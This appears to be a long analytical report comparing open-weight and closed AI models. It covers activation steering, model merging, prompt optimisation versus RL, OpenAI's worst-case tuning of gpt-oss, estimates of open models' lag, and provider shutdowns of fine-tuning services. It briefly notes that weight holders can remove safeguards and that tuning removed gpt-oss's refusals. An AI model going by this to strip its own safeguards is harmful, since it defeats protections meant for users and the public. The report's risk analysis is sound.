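| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations that AxBench counts as fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| Best steering vector, trained with gradients | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

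Stronger steering put more of the concept into the answers but made them less relevant to the request. Prompting scored much higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while the best steering vector didn't improve. Prompting's advantage could be even larger on a strong closed model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They chose directions by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They call the comparison with prompting arguably unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to a customer who only wants a result.

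AxBench measures control over content, and steering towards a behaviour can reduce a model's ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion weights towards and away from seven behaviours, including flattery and inventing facts. For each one, Raj chose the setting with the strongest effect among those that seemed to lower scores by at most 3 points on any of three general benchmarks. On new questions, 40 of the 55 chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

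The same settings lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on school mathematics, which wasn't among the three benchmarks. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Steering also worked less well outside multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers, it increased or reduced flattery as intended, but steering either towards or away from invented facts produced slightly more of them.

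### Steering for better reasoning

Vectors trained for a task can improve a model's ability on it. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector after every layer and trained only those vectors with reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems with known answers. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 in all, compared with 8 billion weights. These are the scores when training and test problems came from the same collection:

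| Model and test | Untrained | Vectors only | LoRA adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, school mathematics | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

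The rows for the base Llama model exaggerate the gain, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, and base models rarely do that. The Instruct model already follows instructions, so its gains of 21 and 18 points are better evidence.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors do. The one at the last layer mainly made the model start its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". A prompt or a logit bias on the first token could probably achieve that part of the effect.

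Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered a base model using a reasoning model that other developers had trained from it. Both models processed the same text, and whenever their predictions for the next token differed, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The software then added the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

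When the reasoning model had been trained only by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics. With a 32-billion-weight model, steering about 12% of the tokens raised the school mathematics score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. When the reasoning model had been trained by distillation, steering closed only about 11% of the gap.

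Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They note that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation teaches. The method has no direct practical use, because anyone who runs it already has the better model.

These experiments used small models and mostly tested mathematics. A vector computed from examples mainly changes style and behaviour, usually less effectively than a prompt does. Training the vector can improve ability, but this is a form of reinforcement learning that takes little compute and still needs the same gradients.

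### Continued pretraining, longer context and new parts

Anyone with the weights can also resume a model's main training on new text, which developers call continued pretraining. The Japanese model in Sakana AI's merge started as a version of Mistral-7B. Its developers continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, a third of the amount in GPT-3's training data, and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The two stages raised its general Japanese score from 55.7 to 66.1.

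Akiba and colleagues say such training takes more than 10,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $10,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. Merging can reduce the work that follows. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) studies adding the weight changes for a new language to a model that already follows instructions, so that its user doesn't have to repeat the instruction training in every language.

Lengthening the context window also requires changing the model itself. Many models mark each token's position with a pattern of numbers, and they work badly at positions beyond those in their training data. Someone with the weights can rescale the positions so that token 400,000 gets the pattern the model learned for token 100,000, then train the model further on long documents. An API customer is limited to the window the provider has set.

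Weight holders can also add new parts to a model. For example, an image-reading model joins a language model to a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers the language model can process. Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese language model into the language part of an English image-reading model. The merged model described Japanese images better than earlier Japanese image-reading models.

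### Could a provider sell these as services?

Steering is the easiest of these methods to host. The provider's software only has to add one vector to the model's activations at each token, and the customer doesn't need to see any activations. A customer could upload examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour, and the provider could compute the vector and apply it to that customer's requests. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 can already change the model's activations during live requests, though for Anthropic's purposes rather than the customer's.

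Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember, a hosted API that let customers edit the activations of open-weight models. Goodfire's announcement called it the first hosted API of its kind and said it launched with support for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes how customers could search for relevant features, turn them up or down, and save the result as a variant of the model. The financial-software company Ramp built a similar tool on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes how Ramp tried 1,280 combinations of layers and steering strengths to find settings that worked.

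Anyone who can edit a model's weights or activations can also remove its safeguards, so a host has to restrict what customers may change. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* describes removing features linked to dangerous or explicit content and filtering inputs and outputs. Researchers had to apply for access to the removed features.

Ember shows that hosted steering is technically possible, but in February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that its demonstration interface and API were deprecated. The notice gives no reason. Weak demand is one possibility, since AxBench suggests that many customers could get the same effect from a prompt.

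Merging would be harder to sell on a closed model, although the arithmetic is trivial. A provider could add two LoRA adapters that a customer had trained on the same base model, or run Sakana AI's search with the customer's scoring program. But much of the appeal of merging is reusing other people's work. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 public models fine-tuned from a single version of BERT, an early open Google model. GPT-6.2 Astra has no public fine-tuned versions to merge, and a customer's open-weight models come from different base models.

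Continued pretraining needs only the ordinary training calculation, so a training API for open-weight models could support it. The service would need either an adapter large enough to hold what the model learns from billions of tokens or the ability to train the full weights, as Together AI's server software can. The developer of a closed model would have to keep a full private copy of the changed weights for each customer, losing the memory savings that adapters allow.

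## A stronger closed model or a weaker open one: measured comparisons

Someone with an open-weight model can use every method described so far, including merging and activation editing. A customer of a closed model is mostly limited to prompts, tools and repeated sampling, but starts with a stronger model. The better choice depends on how much the extra methods add and how much stronger the closed model is to begin with.

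### Rewriting the prompt or training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt optimiser, GEPA, with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. They gave GRPO 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051. They also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights they could not train.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, plain | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
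|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-document questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Delegating without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Following unusual instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
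| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

On Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. The difference was largest on the two document-search tasks. GRPO gained only one point on the two-document questions. This may be because the plain prompt rarely led to a useful second search, and GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails. GEPA's critic could read the failed searches and write an instruction to fix them.

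GRPO did better on AIME, where the difficulty is the mathematics itself, but the benchmark has only 30 problems. If each was attempted five times, as in another of the paper's experiments, the 6-point lead amounts to nine more correct answers.

The comparison favours GEPA in two ways. Its critic reads written feedback while GRPO receives only a score, and 24,000 attempts is a small number for reinforcement learning, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects used up to hundreds of thousands. They trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO, but full fine-tuning gave similar results. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting the prompt is better when attempts are limited, but weaker evidence of how GRPO would perform with ten times as many. Someone with the weights could also use both methods.

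In AxBench, a written prompt was much better than a LoRA adapter at working a given concept into a model's answers. But for skills such as competition mathematics, training the weights has raised small models' scores by 20 points or more, which a better prompt is unlikely to match.

### Tuned open models against untouched closed ones

In the same table, the open model Qwen3-8B started 7.8 points behind the closed model GPT-4.1 mini. GRPO, which needs the weights, closed less than half of that gap. GEPA closed all of it, raising Qwen3-8B's average to 54.9, against 53.0 for the unoptimised GPT-4.1 mini. The GEPA-optimised Qwen3-8B scored higher on the three tasks that follow a fixed procedure and lower on unusual instructions and both mathematics tests.

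GPT-4.1 mini led the small model by 10.4 points when both were tuned with GEPA, which works through a chat endpoint. The small model beat it only when GPT-4.1 mini was left untuned. Tuning only one of the models is a common flaw in such comparisons. Only methods that a closed model's customers can't use should count as an advantage of having the weights.

Having a model's weights can still help on a narrow task. On mathematics in Japanese, Sakana AI's merged model slightly outscored the closed GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4.

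Longer and more varied work favours the stronger model. Lù and Reddy's web agent came within 10 points of its teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, on WebArena, but succeeded less than a quarter as often on a business platform's longer tasks. Long tasks give a weaker model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from, and a few thousand demonstrations cannot cover them all.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

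Shortly before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, specialist data and tools, and assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed model o3.

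The tuned model scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal tests, though it roughly matched o3 on a set of outside biology tests. Much of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error, and supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several attempts added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general problems, such as losing track of time or giving up too early. The model had already had extensive training for that kind of work before its release.

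OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the tuned model stayed below the "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model.

The study also used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and some scores were uncertain by several points. Wallace and colleagues left the other open-weight models untuned, so gpt-oss looks stronger against them than it would if they had received equal effort. These weaknesses do little to undermine the comparison with o3, because gpt-oss got most of the effort and still fell short.

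On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, while o3, which OpenAI released less than four months earlier, scores 147.3. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0. Even if a user had tuned gpt-oss-120b to match o3's score, it would still have trailed GPT-5 by 2.7 points.

### How many months open-weight models trail

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model followed, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. The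 best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

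The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind.

Some estimates measure the gap for one kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test that uses photos of half-built furniture.

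### One model, six answers

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June 2026, and their results show how much the method matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity, and quoted the developer's own claim. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a rule like Raschka's to a public index.

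| Test | Closed model it resembled | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 at most |
| Public index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| All fields together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Long attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

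The choice of tests probably explains most of the spread. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, or its training data may contain the benchmarks' answers, which is known as contamination. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. But PortBench may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

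Long tasks widen the gap too. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same 32-step simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. By Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

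Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can differ by months depending on the rule for matching models, even when the scores are the same. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Its lag is eight months if it is matched to GPT-5 and five if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* also notes that the first model to reach a given score often got a lucky result, and that this bias may favor closed models because testers run more of them.

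Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into getting the best results from a model. AISI made no special effort with the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Without it, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of those tests. CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests, so ordinary customers might get worse cybersecurity results from those models than CAISI did.

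Forecasts that the gap between open and closed models will close deserve little trust. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index to zero on that date, while warning that a single index was not the whole picture. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### When a tuning gain covers the gap

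CAISI's scale provides a common unit for comparing a gain from tuning with a gap in months. Every 400 points on it multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about level with GPT-5, scored 800, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Leading closed models therefore gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month.

The success rate of Lù and Reddy's web agent rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Its odds of success rose from 0.45 to 0.71, a factor of 1.58, which is equivalent to 79 points or about a month and a half of progress in closed models. The table gives the same conversion for some other gains reported earlier, all of them on small open-weight models.

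| Training and task | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Months of closed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, web tasks | 31.0% | 41.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, competition mathematics | 32.5% | 52.4% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Self-distillation, tool use | 42.9% | 70.6% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Rubric grading by a stronger model, competition mathematics | 15.6% | 45.9% | 4.6 | 4.9 |

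By this rough measure, the larger gains would make up for Raschka's three-month lag, but none would make up for the seven or eight months found on harder tests. The conversion assumes that new models improve at the user's task as fast as they do on CAISI's benchmarks. They may not if the task depends on a company's private filing rules, which general training doesn't teach, and a tuned model could keep its lead much longer on such a task.

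The figures also make tuning look more effective than it would be on larger models, because small models have more room to improve. The models that are only three months behind are large and have already had extensive post-training, and Wallace and colleagues' experience with cybersecurity suggests that further training adds less to them. Someone who wants to train on one machine has to start from a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year or less, a much longer lag to make up than three months.

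### What a new release does to the lead

Suppose a company sorts insurance claims. A closed model gets 80% right, an open-weight model gets 70%, and the same open model gets 85% after tuning, so the company picks the tuned model. If closed models improve by 54 points a month, four months of progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5. The next closed model would then get 93% right, compared with 85% for the tuned model.

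If open-weight models improve at the same pace, the company can start again from a newer one that gets 89% right. Tuning multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.4 last time. If it did so again, the newer model would reach 95% and regain the lead. If tuning multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the model would reach 92% and the closed model would stay ahead. Holding weights is therefore worthwhile only for a company that keeps its examples and its grader, and repeats the training when better open models appear.

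Top scores rise in jumps as new models are released. From Kimi K3.1 Pro's release to 3 December, the top open-weight score on Raschka's index stayed at 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 held the top closed score at 368. A company comparing models early in such a period could reach a different answer from one that compared them a month later.

Price can matter more than a lead in capability. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at list prices, so two attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than one with Opus 4.6. A second attempt is useful when a program can check the result. CAISI found less consistent savings with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

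Many jobs also need only a fixed level of ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Once an open-weight model does a job well enough, customers need a reason to pay for a better closed model on that job, however many months ahead it is.

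## What a provider can withdraw and what stays with the user

The insurance company in the last example regained its lead by training a newer open-weight model on its old examples, which it could do because it had the examples and the grader. If it had tuned a closed model instead, its tuned version would have existed only on the provider's servers, and the provider could have switched it off.

### Who holds the results

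| Product | Who holds it | What it needs to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts and scaffold code | user | any capable model, after retesting |
| Example answers, practice tasks, grader code | user | any service or machine that can train a model |
| Encrypted reasoning from earlier requests | user stores it, but only the provider can read it | the same provider |
| Fine-tuned closed model | provider | the provider's base model |
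| LoRA adapter from a training API | user, after downloading it | the exact base weights |
| Soft prompt or steering vector | whoever trained it | the one model it fits |
| Distilled student or merged model | user | a machine to run it |

Customers sometimes leave things with a provider that they could easily keep themselves. OpenAI let customers save prompts on its platform, run tests there and build agents with Agent Builder. In June 2026, it announced that it would shut down all three on 30 November. It advised customers to copy their prompts into their own code and move their tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

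### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers by email that it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform", according to a customer who quoted the message in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The closure runs alongside the retirement of the models that customers had tuned:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces that 17 models will shut down on 23 October, including o4-mini and its tuned versions |
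| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the 17 models |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
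| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of the last four tunable models, with their tuned versions |

The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead as planned. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* four days later that OpenAI had switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1. By 18 November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so its tuned versions have almost certainly been shut down too.

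In May, OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep running until it deprecated their base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that this wording is wrong by OpenAI's own definitions, under which a model becomes deprecated on the day OpenAI announces its deprecation. OpenAI had deprecated o4-mini in April, and its tuned versions were still running in October. The promise only makes sense if "deprecated" means "shut down". OpenAI's policy was more generous in 2023, when two notices assured customers that retiring a base model would not affect the versions they had already tuned.

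In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another expected six months' notice before any shutdown, the minimum OpenAI promises for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gave three months' notice and, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), no reason. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have eight days to use the result.

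Customers can't retrain on a newer OpenAI model, because none of the recommended replacements accepts fine-tuning. Some replacements will also shut down soon. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano, but it has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who switched on 23 October would have to switch again 160 days later.

Microsoft sets its own dates for the same models. In June 2026, it planned to keep running tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until October 2027, roughly nine to twelve months longer than OpenAI. An OpenAI customer can't transfer a tuned model to Microsoft and would have to upload the training data and pay for a new tuning job there. Under Microsoft's June schedule, GPT-4.1 closed to new tuning customers on 14 October, the same day OpenAI announced its shutdown.

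A customer who loses a tuned model keeps the examples and the grader, which usually take far more work than the training run. The o4-mini job described earlier would have cost about $406. A grader written in Python can score answers for another training API almost unchanged. A grader that relied on an OpenAI model needs a new judge if OpenAI also retires that model, and the new judge may score differently. Before the shutdown, a customer could also have saved the tuned model's answers and used them to train an open-weight model, if OpenAI's terms allowed it.

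### The argument for access that can end

The power to switch a model off is a governance reason to keep it behind an API. Shevlane starts from the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. Anyone who publishes a model's weights faces this problem. A developer who offers an API can monitor how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and narrow or withdraw access if the model causes serious harm.

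Providers can interrupt or withdraw access to the models they host. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes automatic checks that can stop a conversation for review when GPT-6 Astra is working as an agent. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Fable 5 had been out for two weeks at most. No developer or government could have disabled a model that people had already downloaded.

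The order covered only foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality. Later versions of Fable are generally available.

Providers can also withdraw access from particular groups. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's regional ban to businesses controlled from places such as China, wherever they operate. An update that took effect on 12 November 2026 clarified these rules. Residence and company ownership determine who may use Claude, and Anthropic may require identity checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

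Some users say they lost their accounts because of these checks. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from people who verified their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. It adds that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed experiences, and some could still use Claude after the policy changed. If Anthropic did close accounts over a passport alone, it went further than a rule based on residence and ownership.

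Under its newest restriction, which starts on 20 November 2026, OpenAI screens outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A service's customers can lose access because of a decision about the service, even if they have broken no rules.

These cases show that a provider can end access within days, but they are weaker evidence that providers do so when a model causes harm. The June order came from a government, and Anthropic objected to it. OpenAI said the October shutdown was meant to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

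### Changes without notice

A provider can also change a model without changing its name, and sometimes it tells customers. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, and suggested that customers rerun their tests. Providers don't announce every change, and Chauvin and colleagues used logprobs to look for unannounced ones.

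Their method sends the one-letter prompt "x" many times in each of two periods, asking for one token and its top logprobs. It averages each token's logprob within each period, then averages the gaps between the two periods across tokens. Suppose the toy model's logprobs for "hot", "on" and "blue" average −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in the first period and −0.46, −1.26 and −2.46 in the second. The gaps are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, which average about 0.08. To test whether chance could explain this, the method shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

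Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. The score in the table measures how well each test separates changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cost is for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
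| Comparing the wording of sampled replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob test could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three tests performed poorly on LoRA adapters, which change the weights far less.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about specific changes but would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

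The method can't show whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software. The count probably also misses many small changes, because the live monitor ignored average gaps below 1.0. A much smaller gap can matter to a customer. In the shop's complaint classifier, the third message had a 0.14 probability of "Yes", above the threshold of 0.09. If the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" moved by 0.6 in favour of "No", that probability would fall to 0.08 and the shop would miss the complaint.

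Customers of the newest closed models can't use this method because those models don't return logprobs. They can still run a fixed set of questions on a schedule, which costs a few hundred dollars a year, an amount that a business that depends on one model can afford. Someone who runs a model from their own copy of the weights knows that the weights stay the same until they replace the file, and can choose when to update the serving software.

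### Moving prompts and scaffolds to a new model

When a model retires, its prompts and scaffolds may need two kinds of repair, the first of which is technical. For example, OpenAI supports tool calls on GPT-6 Astra only through its newer Responses API. An agent built on the older chat endpoint stops working when it moves to Astra, until its owner rewrites its tool-calling code. GPT-6 Luna, which replaces GPT-4.1 mini, reasons by default. Digital Matters warns that this can slow replies and break tool calls in older plugins.

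The second repair is to the wording and settings, which may suit the old model better than the new one. In Agrawal and colleagues' test of GEPA, prompts optimised for one model kept about three-quarters of their gain on another. Suppose a company moved from GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 65.2 with its best prompts, to a model on which those prompts added 9.0 points instead of 12.2. To match the old score, the new model would need to score 56.2 without the prompts, about 3 points more than GPT-4.1 mini did. A model released a year or more later can easily make up that gap.

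Some methods don't carry over to another model at all. Lee and colleagues' retrieved examples helped one model but slightly lowered the scores of two others. Microsoft also warns that a new model can silently change reply formats and tool use, according to a news.baeke.info summary (2026) of its advice on model migration. It recommends sending a small share of real traffic to the new model first, because offline tests miss some problems. In its worked example, the work ends up split between models instead of moving entirely to the new one.

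Repairing a prompt can be cheap if the customer has kept the practice tasks and the scoring program. GEPA's longest run with Qwen3-8B took about 7,100 attempts. If each attempt used 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, repeating the run on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $6, plus the cost of the critic's calls.

Lower prices also reduce the cost of losing a tuned model. In the earlier calculation, the worked examples that tuning can replace cost $36,000 over a million requests. At Luna's price of $0.10 per million input tokens, they would cost $1,200. Some jobs will still need tuning, because a prompt full of examples doesn't always work as well.

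Some customers have handed the scaffold to the provider. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, runs the agent loop, shortens the history and recovers from failures on OpenAI's side. On 30 October, OpenAI made the history shortening run in the background by default and noted that this might use more tokens. Customers who wanted the old behaviour had to change a setting. Customers of the API still keep their own instructions and tools, but they would have to build or find a new loop to move to another company's model.

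### What withdrawal cannot undo

Ending access stops future use of one company's service but does not affect what customers have already collected. Lù and Reddy's web agent would work just as well if Google had switched off its teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, the day after training ended. Similarly, banning a distiller protects a provider's later models, but the distiller can still train on the answers it has saved.

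A customer who loses one provider can often turn to another. A single developer's model may also have several hosts, as OpenAI's models do with Microsoft and Amazon. A developer that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would need every host to act together. In the ordinary retirement of o4-mini, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions running for a year after OpenAI stopped running them.

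Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly three to eight months, so withdrawing the best closed model keeps its abilities from a determined user for only about that long. That delay could be valuable if the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because defenders would have time to fix them. Withdrawing an old model such as GPT-4.1 does almost nothing for safety, since anyone can download a stronger one.

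### When a host drops an open-weight model

Companies that host open-weight models retire them too. Microsoft scheduled Llama 3.1 405B to leave its platform in June 2026 and DeepSeek's R1 in August. It also set end dates in July or August for 13 open-weight models that it offered through Fireworks. One of these was GPT-OSS-120B, which Microsoft also sold directly with no end date.

When a provider retires an open-weight model, a customer can usually find the same weights elsewhere, which is rarely possible with a closed model. If no other host offers the model, the customer has to run it. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB and needs six 80 GB GPUs, which would cost about $4,400 a month at an assumed $1 an hour each. Anyone who tunes a model through a training API should therefore keep a copy of the base weights along with the adapter.

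Licences can also limit what people may do with a copy. OpenAI published GPT-OSS-120B under Apache 2.0, whose copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable. Meta can terminate its Llama 3.1 licence if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta can enforce this against a company with a public product, but it has no way to see or delete a file on someone's own computer.
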